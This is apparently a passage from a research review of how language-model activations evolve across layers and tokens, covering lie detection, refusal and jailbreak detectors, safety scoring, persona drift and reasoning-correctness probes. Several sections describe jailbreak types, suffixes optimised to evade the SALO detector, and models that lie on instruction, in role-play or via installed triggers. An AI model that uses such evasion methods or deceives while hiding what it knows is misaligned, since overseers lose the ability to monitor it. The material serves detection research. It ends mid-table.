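By the late layers, the activations carry the answer that the model is about to give. A lying model is about to give the opposite answer, so some reversal is unavoidable. Suppose that the factuality direction is a sum of two parts. The part t depends on whether the statement is true, and the part a depends on whether the model is about to say "True" or "False". The direction is then t + a in honest trials and t − a in lying trials. If t and a are at right angles, the cosine between the two directions is

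(‖t‖² − ‖a‖²) / (‖t‖² + ‖a‖²)

| Length of a, relative to t | Cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0° |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 53° |
| 1 | 0 | 90° |
| 2 | −0.6 | 127° |
| 3 | −0.8 | 143° |

In this example, the measured angle grows because the answer part grows as the layers compute the answer, and nothing rotates. The same explanation covers the spatial task, where the answer changes from "left" to "right". It also fits models that fail to lie. *Deception and Jailbreak Sequence* is a forum post that described the rotation earlier and looked for it in 15 models. It reports that Qwen-1.8b-chat could not lie when told to, and that the model's two directions stayed almost parallel up to the last layer.

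Even under this simpler explanation, if t survives in the late layers, the model represents the truth while stating a falsehood, and a suitable probe could detect that truth. Researchers could test whether t survives by looking for a single direction that separates true from false statements under both kinds of prompt.

The six prompts that failed to make Llama lie fit less well. If the model ignores the instruction and answers truthfully, a is the same under both prompts and there should be no reversal. But r was still 1.03 for these prompts, compared with 1.45 for the successful ones. The instruction alone may change the direction partway. Noise always raises r too, because r is the largest drop among 256 pairs of layers. A cosine that only fluctuated between −0.3 and 0.3 would give an r of about 0.6.

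### The instruction or the behaviour

Yang and colleagues also followed single trials by projecting each layer's activation onto three directions, which separate true from false statements, honest from lying trials, and successful lies from failed ones. The projected paths started close together and separated at around layer 9. Along the honest–lying direction, failed lies, in which the model was instructed to lie but told the truth, followed the same path as successful ones, so this direction tracks the instruction. Along the success direction, failed lies followed the same path as honest trials, so this direction is closer to a measure of behaviour.

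A classifier given the three projections at every layer distinguished honest trials, lies and failed lies with 90% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. On system prompts not seen in training, its accuracy was 77%. Yang and colleagues conclude that the classifier does not rely merely on wording, but all the honest trials had the same system prompt, so it could have recognised them by that prompt. If it did so perfectly and guessed between lies and failed lies, it would score 67% with groups of equal size, and only the remaining 10 points would reflect what the language model did. The researchers do not compare the classifier with a linear probe at one layer, so it is also unclear whether using the path across layers improves accuracy.

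The location of the parts that affect the answer is better evidence. Each layer's attention step consists of several units called heads. Using a technique called activation patching, Yang and colleagues replaced the output of one head at a time in an honest run with its average output in lying runs, then measured how far the model's preference shifted towards the wrong answer. Most heads had little or no effect, and the few that mattered were in layers 13 to 15. Patching up to 30 of the most important heads together changed the answer and produced the rotation at the same time, while patching random heads did almost nothing. The researchers conclude that the lie and the rotation have a common cause, but do not claim that the rotation causes the lie.

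The paths therefore diverge about four layers before the heads that most affect the answer. The forum post reports a similar order in Llama-2-7b-chat, where honest and lying prompts separated at layers 8 to 9, true and false statements separated at layers 13 to 14, and the rotation began at layers 13 to 15. The first divergence probably reflects the instruction, and differences in behaviour become visible later.

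A further experiment removed the instruction to lie. The model played roles such as a Volkswagen salesman whom a customer asks about the rigged emissions test. The prompt told the model to make the sale but did not mention lying, and the model sometimes lied and sometimes told the truth. The rotation appeared here too. A classifier trained on these trials reached 82% accuracy on them, but one trained on the explicit instructions reached only 68%. That is again close to the 67% it could get by recognising the honest control prompt and guessing between the other two groups, if all three were equally common.

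Researchers could better separate behaviour from instruction by sampling many answers to the same role-play prompt and comparing the runs that end in a lie with those that do not. The activations before the first sampled word would be identical in both groups, so any difference would have to arise while the model writes. If those activations already determine whether the model lies, all the runs should end the same way.

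### Where a refusal forms

Studies of refusal compare harmful and harmless requests that are otherwise worded the same. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, ICML 2026) used pairs such as "How to make a bomb?" and "How to make a cake?". Earlier work had treated refusal as a single direction in activation space, usually read from the last token of the prompt. Hu and colleagues instead looked for the layers and tokens that refusal comes from. They copied the activations at one token, over three successive layers, from the harmful run into the harmless one and checked whether the model then refused the harmless request.

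As expected, copying activations from before the word that differs had no effect, because they are identical in both runs, and copying those at the harmful word itself could trigger a refusal. Copying those at the next token had little effect in the early layers but a strong effect in the middle layers. The effect then weakened over later tokens and partly recovered at the last one. Across 40 pairs of prompts, it also moved to deeper layers as the distance from the harmful word increased. Hu and colleagues call this pattern the refusal trajectory. It shows the tokens and layers at which copying is enough to cause a refusal, so it is not a path through state space in the usual sense.

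In a larger test on Llama-3.2-3B with 160 pairs, copying the activations at the token after the harmful word caused a refusal in over 60% of cases at the best layers, compared with about 30% for the last token. When the researchers copied activations at six tokens at once, the group ending at the last token did as well or slightly better. The prompts were short, so this group often included the token after the harmful word. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that these experiments show certain activations are sufficient to cause a refusal, but not that they are necessary.

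The pattern suggests a way to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with a harmful request it would normally refuse. Text an attacker adds after the request can suppress the signal at the last token, but it cannot change the activations at the request's own tokens, because those do not depend on later tokens. This reasoning does not apply to attacks that rewrite the request or put text before it.

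### SALO

Hu and colleagues built a detector called SALO on this idea. It takes the activations from about eleven middle layers at every token of a prompt. Small filters, each covering three layers and two, three or five tokens, slide over these activations. A linear classifier then combines the strongest response from each filter into a score. They trained SALO on about 5,500 harmful and harmless prompts, after removing those marked as jailbreaks. They set the threshold so that SALO flagged 10% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which includes many safe requests that look dangerous.

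The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts that SALO and a linear probe detected at this threshold:

| Type of prompt | Qwen2.5-7B (SALO / probe) | Mistral-7B (SALO / probe) | Llama-3.1-8B (SALO / probe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 99.0 / 99.0 | 99.0 / 98.7 | 98.3 / 93.4 |
| Suffix found by an optimisation algorithm | 88.3 / 82.9 | 96.5 / 71.0 | 85.4 / 64.2 |
| Attacker begins the model's answer | 99.4 / 96.5 | 99.4 / 68.1 | 98.8 / 87.3 |
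| Request disguised in fluent text | 98.8 / 99.2 | 98.8 / 32.0 | 100.0 / 98.8 |

The advantage over the probe is large for Mistral and small for Qwen. Other baselines failed mainly on particular kinds of attack. A filter for improbable text caught all the optimised suffixes, which look like gibberish, but none of the disguised requests to Mistral. GradSafe, which analyses the model's gradients, caught at most 12% of the attacks that supply the start of the model's answer.

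A static refusal direction did worst. When read from the last token in Llama, it caught 0.4% of the optimised suffixes, but it also caught only 13% of the undisguised requests. When averaged over all tokens, it caught every attack but only 32% of the undisguised requests, and it separated safe from unsafe prompts in XSTest no better than chance. The averaged score may reflect the length or style of the attacks. These two baselines are therefore too weak to show how much a detector gains from using the trajectory.

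A better comparison is a variant of SALO in which Hu and colleagues reduced the filters to a single layer and token, so the detector could not respond to patterns across neighbouring activations. In Llama, this variant still caught 80.0% of the optimised suffixes and 98.0% of the disguised requests, and it did slightly better than the full version on the other two types. When they averaged the filter responses instead of keeping only the strongest one, detection of disguised requests fell from 100% to zero. Most of SALO's success seems to come from searching every token for a strong local signal. Following that signal across layers and tokens adds about five percentage points on optimised suffixes.

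Keeping the strongest response may cause more false alarms on longer prompts, because each extra token is another chance for one. If a ten-token prompt had a 10% chance of a false alarm and the positions were independent, a 200-token prompt would have a chance of 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. Neighbouring tokens are not independent and training should reduce the problem, so the real chance may be much lower. However, Hu and colleagues set the threshold on XSTest alone, and they acknowledge that this does not replace testing on the mix of prompts in a real deployment. Testing on long harmless prompts would be especially useful because jailbreaks are often long.

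The detection rates also count attacks that would have failed anyway. Even without a detector, 88% of the optimised suffixes failed against Llama. In a separate test on 70 prompts with Qwen, 18 attacks produced harmful content, and SALO detected 17 of them. The researchers then optimised the suffixes to evade SALO as well. Eleven prompts escaped detection, but only one of these produced harmful content, and that one was merely a request for a review of a product the writer had not used. In at least one other case, the suffix made the request unintelligible to the model.

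Hu and colleagues conclude that an attacker cannot suppress the signal without destroying the harmful meaning. Testing one setting with 50 optimisation steps and 70 prompts is not enough to establish this, particularly as the attack gave evasion five times the weight of producing harmful content. They also say that SALO may miss encoded requests that the model fails to decode, since the model must recognise a request as harmful before a refusal signal can form. They have not tested SALO on models of 70 billion parameters or more.

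### Scoring the safety of a whole model

*N-GLARE* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses trajectories to rank models by safety. Developers usually measure safety by red teaming, in which people or other models attack a model and then judge its answers. N-GLARE instead compares activations, without generating answers, under four conditions: ordinary prompts, plainly harmful prompts, jailbreaks and an idealised refusal.

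Each state in these paths is the last token's activation just before the model would reply, averaged over the lower, middle or upper layers. For a dialogue, the path runs from turn to turn. For a single prompt, the researchers create a path by giving the model longer and longer portions of the text. They rescale every path so that progress along it runs from 0 to 1.

They then apply PCA to the activations from ordinary prompts and keep the main components. The part of any activation that these components cannot reconstruct is its residual, which points away from ordinary activity. At each step, they measure the angle between the direction of movement and the residual. An angle below 90 degrees means the path is moving further from ordinary activity.

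Finally, they compare the distributions of angles under two conditions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 bits for identical distributions and 1 bit for distributions with no overlap. If we counted only whether each step moved away, and 20% of steps did so on ordinary paths and 80% on jailbreak paths, the divergence would be 0.28 bits. Combining these values over the whole path gives a score for the model.

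Lin and colleagues report that the resulting rankings were highly consistent with those from red teaming across more than 40 models and 20 strategies, at less than 1% of the cost. For Qwen3-4B, ordinary and jailbreak paths were further apart in a version with safety training than in the base version or one with the safety training removed. This comparison is more convincing than one between unrelated models because the architecture and prompts are the same.

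The score expected by chance depends on the text. If successive states were independent, the expected angle would be 120 degrees if the residual contained half of their variance and 103 degrees if it contained a tenth. Jailbreaks often contain unusual text, so a larger share of their activity may fall outside the components fitted to ordinary prompts. The two sets of angles could then differ even in a model with no safety training. Testing equally unusual but harmless prompts would show how much of the score is due to unusual text. Oddly, the safer models' jailbreak paths were further from the idealised refusal, when one might expect them to be closer.

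### Drift over a conversation

Most of these experiments use a single prompt, but Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, followed Gemma 3 27B through whole conversations, measuring once per turn. They appended a yes-or-no question, supplied each possible answer separately, and recorded the activation at the answer. They trained a linear probe to distinguish factual answers from false ones, using general questions with no conversation before them. The margin is the probe's score for the factual answer minus its score for the false one, summed over questions. A negative margin means that the probe scores the false answers higher in total.

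The researchers reversed the margin just by telling the model that it was "opposite day" and adding two examples of reversed answers. The probe had apparently learned which answer the model was supposed to give, much like part a in the lying experiments. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a new probe on ordinary and opposite-day prompts together, and it could distinguish factual from false answers in both cases. This is close to a test of whether part t survives, and the result suggests that Gemma still represents the facts when it follows an instruction to reverse its answers.

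The new probe still failed in longer conversations. In one, a model discussed its own consciousness, and in another, it described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. Gemma had not written either conversation, but the researchers replayed them as though it had and then asked their questions. The margin stayed roughly the same for general science questions but became negative for questions about the conversation's topic. Gemma's accuracy also fell, from 78% to zero on the chakra questions but only from 99% to 95% on general questions.

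Several variations help to explain the change:

- When Gemma took part in the consciousness conversation itself, the result was similar.
- When the text was an argument between two models about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth with the speaker.
- After science-fiction stories on related themes, it changed much less.
- When the model criticised its earlier claims about chakras, the margin partly recovered.

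Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the activations reflect the role the model is playing and that its underlying knowledge has not changed. The swings between speakers fit this interpretation well. The consciousness questions are harder to interpret because the researchers had to decide which answers counted as factual. They included the chakra conversation partly to have less ambiguous answers. The tests covered only a few conversations. The change was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and slight in the 4-billion-parameter version.

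A developer who tested this probe in long conversations, but only with general questions, would conclude that it still worked, even though it would classify false claims as factual on the topic where the model had gone wrong. Directions used to change behaviour can fail in the same way. After the chakra conversation, adding a direction that normally made Gemma answer "yes" had the opposite effect on the chakra questions, although it worked as expected on the consciousness questions.

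Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured a broader kind of drift. The assistant axis is the direction found by taking a model's average activation in its normal role as a helpful assistant and subtracting its average over many other roles, chosen from a list of 275 that included a pirate and a ghost. They then had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns with Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

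In conversations about coding and writing, all three models stayed near the assistant end of the axis. In therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, they moved away from it. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the position of the next reply, but only about 10% of the variance in the change from the previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends mostly on the latest message and less on where the model was before.

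If so, the drift in the plots largely follows the user's messages and depends little on the model's earlier positions. But the low figure for the change in position is weak evidence for this. When a conversation stays on one subject, successive messages predict similar positions, so there is little change to explain. A regression on both the latest message and the previous position would show whether the earlier path matters.

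Position on the axis is also related to later behaviour. Lu and colleagues asked Qwen to play a role and answer a harmless question, and then asked it one of 440 harmful questions. They repeated this with 2,750 combinations of role and first question. The further the first reply was from the assistant end, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52 across the models. Replies near the assistant end were rarely followed by harmful ones, but replies far from it could be followed by either kind. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant end, but the demon gave more harmful answers. A monitor based on this axis could therefore flag a conversation for closer inspection, but would need other information to tell a harmless role from a dangerous one.

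### Instructed lies and strategic deception

In Yang and colleagues' main condition, the user tells the model to lie, so a model that lies is doing as asked. The worry in AI safety is strategic deception, in which a model knows the truth and hides it for a goal of its own. In that case, no instruction would mark when the paths should diverge, and researchers might have no honest run of the same model for comparison. The salesman experiment comes closer to strategic deception because the model chooses whether to lie, but its goal still comes from the prompt.

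Training a model to give false answers does not solve the problem either. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) calls this synthetic dishonesty, because a model that learns to give wrong answers need not keep any representation of the right ones. Zolfaghari trained two versions of each of five models, one on correct answers and one on plausible wrong answers. Linear probes distinguished the activations of the two versions almost perfectly.

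Most of that success does not require anything specific to dishonesty. A control experiment showed that this kind of training leaves a strong trace in the activations regardless of the training data, although Zolfaghari found that the trace was largely distinct from the honesty-related signal. When Zolfaghari reworded the questions, the direction that had separated the two versions performed close to chance. Steering along that direction to change the models' answers was inconclusive, because pushes large enough to have an effect made the text less fluent.

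A closer test would need a model that demonstrably knows the answer and that training has given a reason to hide it in some situations but not others. Researchers could ask it the same question in both kinds of situation, without mentioning lying in either prompt. Zolfaghari cites a step in this direction, in which probes detected deceptive states with near-perfect accuracy in models trained to misbehave when they encounter a particular trigger. However, the researchers had installed the behaviour and knew the trigger, so they knew which activations to compare.

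## Trajectories of correct and incorrect reasoning

A model's activations just before it answers help predict whether the answer will be right. The path to those activations is worth recording only if it improves that prediction, and researchers have tested this in two ways. In one, the model processes a question followed by an answer from a dataset, and a classifier uses the activations to predict whether the answer is right. The right and wrong answers are to the same questions, but they differ in wording and length. In the other, the model writes its own solution. Wrong solutions then come mostly from hard problems, so the path may reflect only how hard the problem was.

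### Chain of thought as movement

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to write intermediate steps before its answer, for example by adding "Let's think step by step" to the question. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) used the Hopfieldian view of the brain to explain its effect in *Understanding Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought from the Hopfieldian View*. They treated the added instruction as a stimulus, the activations it changes as a neural population, and reasoning as movement between representation spaces.

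In practice, each representation space is a single direction. The researchers found it much as Zou and colleagues found their reading vectors. They compared the activations at the last token of 128 questions with and without the instruction, and kept one direction for each of the last five layers. To locate an error in a written solution, they take the dot product of these directions with the activations after every token, subtract a threshold and average over the layers. If the score turns negative, the reasoning has left the space, and they mark that token as an error.

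The evidence for this method is a handful of examples. In one, Llama-2-7B-Chat confuses hours with minutes, and the score turns negative at those words. Hu and colleagues do not report how many errors the method finds in a larger set of solutions, or how many correct tokens it flags as errors. The score also barely uses the path, because it is based on each activation's position along a fixed direction.

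They tested the account more directly by leaving out the instruction and adding the directions to the model's activations instead. If the instruction works by moving activations along these directions, adding them should have a similar effect. On puzzles about whether a coin is still heads up after several people may have flipped it, the instruction raised the accuracy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 68.9% to 90.5%, but adding the directions raised it only to 76.4%. Worked examples raised it to 96.5%, and adding the corresponding directions raised it only to 70.3%. The directions therefore capture only a small part of what the prompts do. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the instruction and its directions each added one or two points, but the researchers had chosen how strongly to add the directions based on the resulting accuracy on each dataset.

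Hu and colleagues also found that accuracy usually varied less between differently worded instructions with the push. This is weak evidence of robustness, because a push that changes little will also give stable results.

### Classifying answers by their displacements

Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026), in *Truth as a Trajectory*, used the whole grid of layers and tokens. They pass a question and one candidate answer through the model and calculate the displacement at every token and layer:

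d(t, l) = h(t, l+1) − h(t, l)

Subtracting a token's activation before a layer from its activation after that layer gives the displacement, which is what the layer adds. The researchers join the displacements into one sequence, with all the layers of token 1 first, then all the layers of token 2, and so on. A text of 50 tokens in a 32-layer model gives roughly 1,600 displacements. An LSTM, a small recurrent network, processes the sequence and outputs the probability that the answer is correct. The researchers expected the subtraction to cancel whatever stays the same from layer to layer, such as the identity of the word, which would keep the LSTM from relying on vocabulary.

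The researchers had first tried fixed rules, which score an answer by one measurement of its path, such as its speed, acceleration, curvature or total length. Speed did best, but no measurement consistently matched the accuracy that Llama-3.1-8B reaches by choosing the answer to which it assigns the highest probability, even though the researchers used the correct answers to search for rules. The results for Qwen2.5-14B were less consistent still. The paper opens with a plot in which correct answers follow smoother paths than incorrect ones, but the researchers chose the projection using labels that marked each answer as correct or incorrect, which they acknowledge exaggerates the separation.

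The LSTM did better than a linear probe trained on the middle-layer activation at the answer's last token. The researchers trained both on one multiple-choice dataset at a time and tested them on eight others, which covered school science, everyday situations and reading comprehension. With Llama, the LSTM's average on the unseen datasets was higher for all eight training sets, by 0.8 to 11.7 percentage points.

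Two test datasets, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) and Story Cloze (choosing the better of two endings to a story), account for most of this advantage. The LSTM's average lead is 5.7 points over all 64 combinations of training set and unseen test set. Without BoolQ and Story Cloze as test sets, the lead falls to 0.8 points, and the probe wins 26 of the remaining 49 combinations. Damirchi and colleagues describe the LSTM's losses as few and marginal, but the largest is 16 points. The BoolQ scores are also odd, because an LSTM trained on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, scored 97% on BoolQ, while one trained on BoolQ itself scored 85%.

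They also say that their method consistently outperforms the answers the language model gives after seeing a few solved examples. But those answers averaged 75.7% over the nine datasets, and only three of the eight LSTMs had a higher average.

### What the classifier needs

Several variants show which parts of the input matter. The table gives Llama's average accuracy on unseen datasets, in percent:

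| Input to the classifier | Trained on ARC-Challenge | Trained on ARC-Easy | Trained on OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One activation (linear probe) | 70.5 | 71.0 | 65.1 |
| One layer, all tokens | 70.4 | 70.8 | – |
| Last token, all layers | 73.7 | 76.1 | – |
| All displacements, order ignored | 73.2 | 72.8 | 72.7 |
| All displacements, in order | 79.3 | 76.3 | 76.8 |
| All activations, in order | 83.6 | 76.6 | 69.9 |

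An LSTM on the last token's depth trajectory scores 3 to 5 points higher than a probe on a single activation, which is evidence that several layers together contain more usable information than one. But the LSTM is also far more flexible, with 4.8 million parameters against the probe's roughly 4,000, so part of the gain may come from its size. Comparing it with an equally large network on a single activation would separate the effect of size from the effect of using several layers.

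Using order appears to add 4 to 6 points. However, the version that ignores order averages all the displacements, so it loses the layer and token each one came from. The LSTM may use order only to locate the informative displacements, such as those in the middle layers of the last token. Labelling every displacement with its layer and token before averaging would be a fairer test of whether the sequence itself matters.

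The last two rows contradict the idea that displacements are the key ingredient. Plain activations did better for one training set, about equally well for another and worse for the third. This is less surprising if we add the displacements up:

d(t, 0) + d(t, 1) + ... + d(t, L−1) = h(t, L) − h(t, 0)

If a token's activations along one axis are 2, 5 and 6, its displacements are 3 and 1, and their sum, 4, is the final activation relative to the first. An LSTM can learn to do this addition because it keeps a running memory. Subtracting consecutive activations therefore removes only the starting point, but it makes the remaining information harder to use.

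### Adding location

*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) argues that displacements leave out too much, because the meaning of a movement depends on where it starts. If the correct answer corresponds to position 3 on some axis, a step of +1 from 2 reaches it, but the same step from 3 moves past it.

The researchers kept the LSTM and added two descriptions of location, both taken from six layers between layer 8 and layer 28 of Llama. They first scaled every activation to length 1. The "region" description then compresses the answer's last token to one of 128 codes (at most 7 bits). The "direction" description keeps more detail, with eight numbers per layer for each token of the answer. The researchers limited the detail in both because a full activation would let the classifier rely on the answer's wording.

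They trained on each of six datasets in turn and counted a question as correct if the right answer scored higher than every wrong one. The table compares their averages on unseen datasets with those in *Truth as a Trajectory*, all for Llama-3.1-8B. "Original" marks the results from Damirchi and colleagues, and "repeat" marks those from the later paper, which used some different test datasets.

| Trained on | Probe, original | Displacements, original | Probe, repeat | Displacements, repeat | Displacements and location |
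|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 70.5 | 79.3 | 64.1 | 63.2 | 75.2 |
| ARC-Easy | 71.0 | 76.3 | 64.0 | 67.0 | 73.9 |
| OpenBookQA | 65.1 | 76.8 | 56.0 | 60.8 | 70.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 68.8 | 69.6 | 58.1 | 65.7 | 72.7 |
| Social IQa | 59.2 | 64.9 | 55.3 | 62.6 | 72.0 |
| HellaSwag | 62.6 | 68.9 | 45.6 | 58.2 | 66.7 |

Adding location to displacements raised scores by 7 to 12 points. An LSTM five times as large as the whole three-part detector scored about ten points lower than it, so extra parameters do not explain the gain. The three-part detector also had the highest average score with Qwen2.5-14B and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

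### Two papers, one method, different scores

In both papers, displacements beat the probe by about 6 points on average in Llama, but the results for Qwen2.5-14B differ. Both papers report training on ARC-Challenge and testing on ARC-Challenge, ARC-Easy, OpenBookQA and Story Cloze. Displacements averaged 84% and the probe 75% in the original, compared with 74% and 86% in the repeat.

The Story Cloze results suggest that the strength of the probe is part of the problem. Averaged over the six training sets that the papers share, Llama's displacements scored 89% in both papers, while the probe scored 65% in the original and 86% in the repeat.

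The scoring method could explain such a gap. If the original judged each answer separately as right or wrong, a probe that scores every answer in an unfamiliar dataset too high could fail even if it ranks the right answer first. Separate judgments would also change what counts as a good result, because with four choices a classifier that rejects every answer is right 75% of the time, while choosing at random is right 25% of the time. Tuning may also matter, since Damirchi and colleagues searched over several sizes and learning rates for the LSTM, while the later researchers used one recipe.

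The case for combining motion and location has a gap of its own, which is that the researchers add location to motion but do not train a detector on location alone. The closest they come is a version that gives each part its own score:

| Test set | Motion | Region | Direction | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 59.4 | 64.7 | 73.2 | 75.1 |
| Story Cloze | 81.6 | 90.5 | 94.8 | 96.1 |
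| FACTOR-expert (one altered fact) | 40.3 | 41.1 | 69.5 | 57.2 |
| VitaminC (claims and evidence) | 60.3 | 55.9 | 53.1 | 65.0 |

The direction part alone scores within 2 points of the full detector on the two reasoning sets and 12 points above it on FACTOR-expert. Motion is the best single part only on VitaminC. Most of the improvement over the probe may therefore come from a better description of location, and little from movement.

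The boundary between location and movement is also unclear. The direction part includes the activation's orientation at six layers, which gives six points of a depth trajectory that a network could compare to detect movement. Either form can be computed from the other, by adding up displacements or subtracting locations, so the disagreement is largely about which one a small classifier learns from more easily. Researchers could settle it by training the same network on one activation, several activations, displacements, and activations combined with displacements, with equal tuning and the same scoring rule. If several activations did as well as the combination, displacements would add nothing.

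### Wording and length

Multiple-choice questions hold difficulty constant, because the right and wrong answers are to the same question. The answers still differ in their text, and longer answers produce longer sequences, but Damirchi and colleagues give no baseline for answer length.

*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* checks whether answer length predicts correctness. It excludes two datasets because choosing the shortest answer was right 89% and 96% of the time. On the remaining datasets, this rule scored below chance, which the paper takes as a sign that length does not help. But a rule that is reliably wrong also helps, because the answer it picks can be ruled out. On ARC-Challenge, the shortest answer was right 9.8% of the time, so if there were no ties, guessing among the other three would be right 30% of the time, compared with 25%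 for pure guessing. Ties probably explain some of the low scores, since the scoring rule counts a tie as a failure. Testing a rule that picks the longest answer would show how well length predicts the correct answer.

The researchers also tried to reconstruct the wording of the correct answer from each part of the detector. No part explained more than 0.9% of the variance in the wording, compared with 8.6% for the single activation that a probe would use. This comparison favours the detector, because its location parts have only 32 numbers each, while the activation has 4,096. The classifier could also exploit one telling feature, such as how specific an answer is, without preserving much of the wording. Training a text classifier on the answers without the questions would be a more direct test. The researchers did something similar for one of the excluded datasets, where word counts alone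 almost perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones, and the same test would be useful for the datasets they kept.

### A model's own solutions, step by step

Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, tracked the activations of Llama 3.1 8B as it wrote solutions to GSM8K problems. Their prompt made the model begin each step with "Step 1:", "Step 2:" and so on, and put a marker before the final answer. They recorded the activation just before each marker, so a solution with four steps gives a path of five points. Carson and Reisizadeh's switching model used a similar time scale, with one point per sentence.

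Sun and colleagues trained linear probes to distinguish each step from all the others. Step 1 was almost perfectly separable at every layer, and later steps became easier to separate in deeper layers. They compared the base model, a version trained to follow instructions, and a version trained on another model's written reasoning. Probes trained on one version usually worked on the other two with over 90% accuracy. They conclude that the regions exist before any reasoning training, and that this training mainly makes the model approach the region for finished solutions in earlier layers.

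The evidence for that last claim is a probe that detected the end of a solution at layer 0 with over 99% accuracy in the reasoning-trained version, 93% in the base version and 80% in the instruction-trained version. But an activation at layer 0 reflects little more than its own token, so the reasoning-trained version may simply be more consistent about the token it writes before the answer marker. The same explanation fits Step 1, because the text just before it is the end of the prompt, which hardly varies between problems.

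To rule out an effect of the format, the researchers applied the probes to solutions that the model wrote without instructions about steps. Accuracy at the best layers was 83% to 93%. These numbers are hard to interpret because a typical solution gives about 5.5 recorded points, so a classifier that always predicted "not step 3" would be right about 82% of the time. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored only 59%, so the regions are probably real, but a measure that weights both classes equally would show how distinct they are.

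### When right and wrong solutions diverge

At first, correct and incorrect solutions move equally far. In the instruction-trained model's last layer, the distance from Step 1 to Step 2 averaged 170 in both groups. From the last step to the answer marker, it averaged 115 for correct solutions and 102 for incorrect ones. The patterns were similar among solutions with the same number of steps, so length does not explain the difference.

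They then trained classifiers to predict whether the final answer would be right. The table gives the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct solution scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one (0.5 for guessing).

| Information used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Activations at the first two steps, or the change between them | 0.61–0.63 |
| Number of steps | 0.65 |
| Model's output probabilities at each step | 0.77 |
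| Final activation | 0.86 |
| Final activation and the last movement | 0.85 |

The first row averages over layers, and the last three use the best configuration or layer. The highest value from a single run was 0.87, for the final activation and the last movement together. Sun and colleagues conclude that correctness depends on both the model's final state and how the model reaches it. Their average over three runs does not support this, because the final activation alone does just as well as the combination.

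The successful classifiers use an activation from after the last step, when the model has normally worked out its answer, although the paper describes the prediction as happening in mid-reasoning. Predictions made early in the solution are no better than those based on the number of steps. The classifier also depends on the solution's format. Its AUC fell from 0.87 to 0.60 on GSM8K solutions without the prescribed steps. It also fell to 0.73 on MATH-500, a harder set of problems.

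*Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) also found that a reasoning model's activations changed by different amounts in correct and incorrect runs, mostly near the end. A model without reasoning training showed little difference. The researchers stretched or compressed all runs to the same length before comparing them. If incorrect runs hit a length limit more often than correct ones, more of them would end mid-argument, which could by itself produce a late difference.

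### Hard problems and wrong answers

Sun and colleagues controlled for length but not for difficulty. They generated one solution per problem, so whenever they compared a correct solution with an incorrect one, the two came from different problems. If a model solved 90% of easy problems and 50% of hard ones, and the test set had equal numbers of each, a classifier that only recognised hard problems would have an AUC of 0.74, although it could not distinguish a right solution from a wrong one to the same problem.

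Gjølbye and colleagues found that the path still carries information about difficulty after they corrected for length. In competitive programming, they also found that the reasoning models' curvature varied less along the path on harder problems.

*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) tested the confound directly by asking whether a summary of the path improved on a baseline that used only the problem's difficulty. The researchers chose their features and the point of prediction in advance, and they detected no improvement on new problems. They then tried windows from 128 to 2,048 tokens, but none helped. They also closely reconstructed an earlier study in which activations from early in a solution had predicted its correctness. In the reconstruction, the prediction worked across problems but fell to chance when they compared solutions to the same problem.

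This is the strongest evidence against early prediction from the path. It does not rule out a difference near the end, and other features might work where these summaries failed. Researchers could easily make the same comparison for the late classifiers. They would sample many solutions to each problem, keep the problems with both right and wrong answers, and calculate the AUC within each problem, once for the final activation and once for the whole path.

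### Acting on a predicted error

Sun and colleagues used their classifier to decide when to intervene. Adding "Wait, let me double check" before every answer lowered accuracy by 30.5 points, because it disrupted many correct solutions. Adding it only to the 12% of solutions that the classifier flagged lowered accuracy by 0.7 points. The best text to add was another step marker, which raised accuracy by 0.9 points. It corrected 26 of the 90 flagged solutions that were wrong and spoiled 14 that were right, a net gain of 12 in 1,319 problems. The classifier therefore helps limit the harm from intervening, but it doesn't show how to fix a solution that is probably wrong.

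Their other intervention averages the activations of correct solutions at each step to obtain an "ideal trajectory". If a new solution strays too far from it, at one step or in total, they push the activation back. Accuracy rose from 75.4% to 83.0% on problems where the model's original solution had six steps, and from 67.7% to 75.4% on those with seven. It hardly changed for shorter solutions. These gains are consistent with 13 more correct answers among 171 six-step problems and 5 more among 65 seven-step problems, which would add about 1.4 points over the whole test set if nothing else changed.

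The push made few correct solutions incorrect, so it may have a real effect on long ones. But early steps look much the same in right and wrong solutions, and the average path may describe a typical solution more than a correct one. Pushing activations towards the average of the incorrect solutions would test this. If accuracy rose by the same amount, the benefit would come from keeping the model near its usual path, whether or not that path leads to the right answer.

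## Steering a model along a path

A steering vector pushes every activation in the same direction by the same amount. This suits a concept that varies along a straight line, but the activations for some concepts lie on a curve, and a constant push soon moves them off it. Researchers have recently tried to steer along the curve, and to correct or retrain models whose activations leave the intended path.

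### The days of the week on a circle

When Llama 3.1 8B answers questions about the days of the week, its activations for the seven answers form a loop in calendar order. Suppose that the loop is a circle of radius 1:

| Day | Position |
|---|---|
| Monday | (1.00, 0.00) |
| Tuesday | (0.62, 0.78) |
| Wednesday | (−0.22, 0.97) |
| Thursday | (−0.90, 0.43) |
| Friday | (−0.90, −0.43) |
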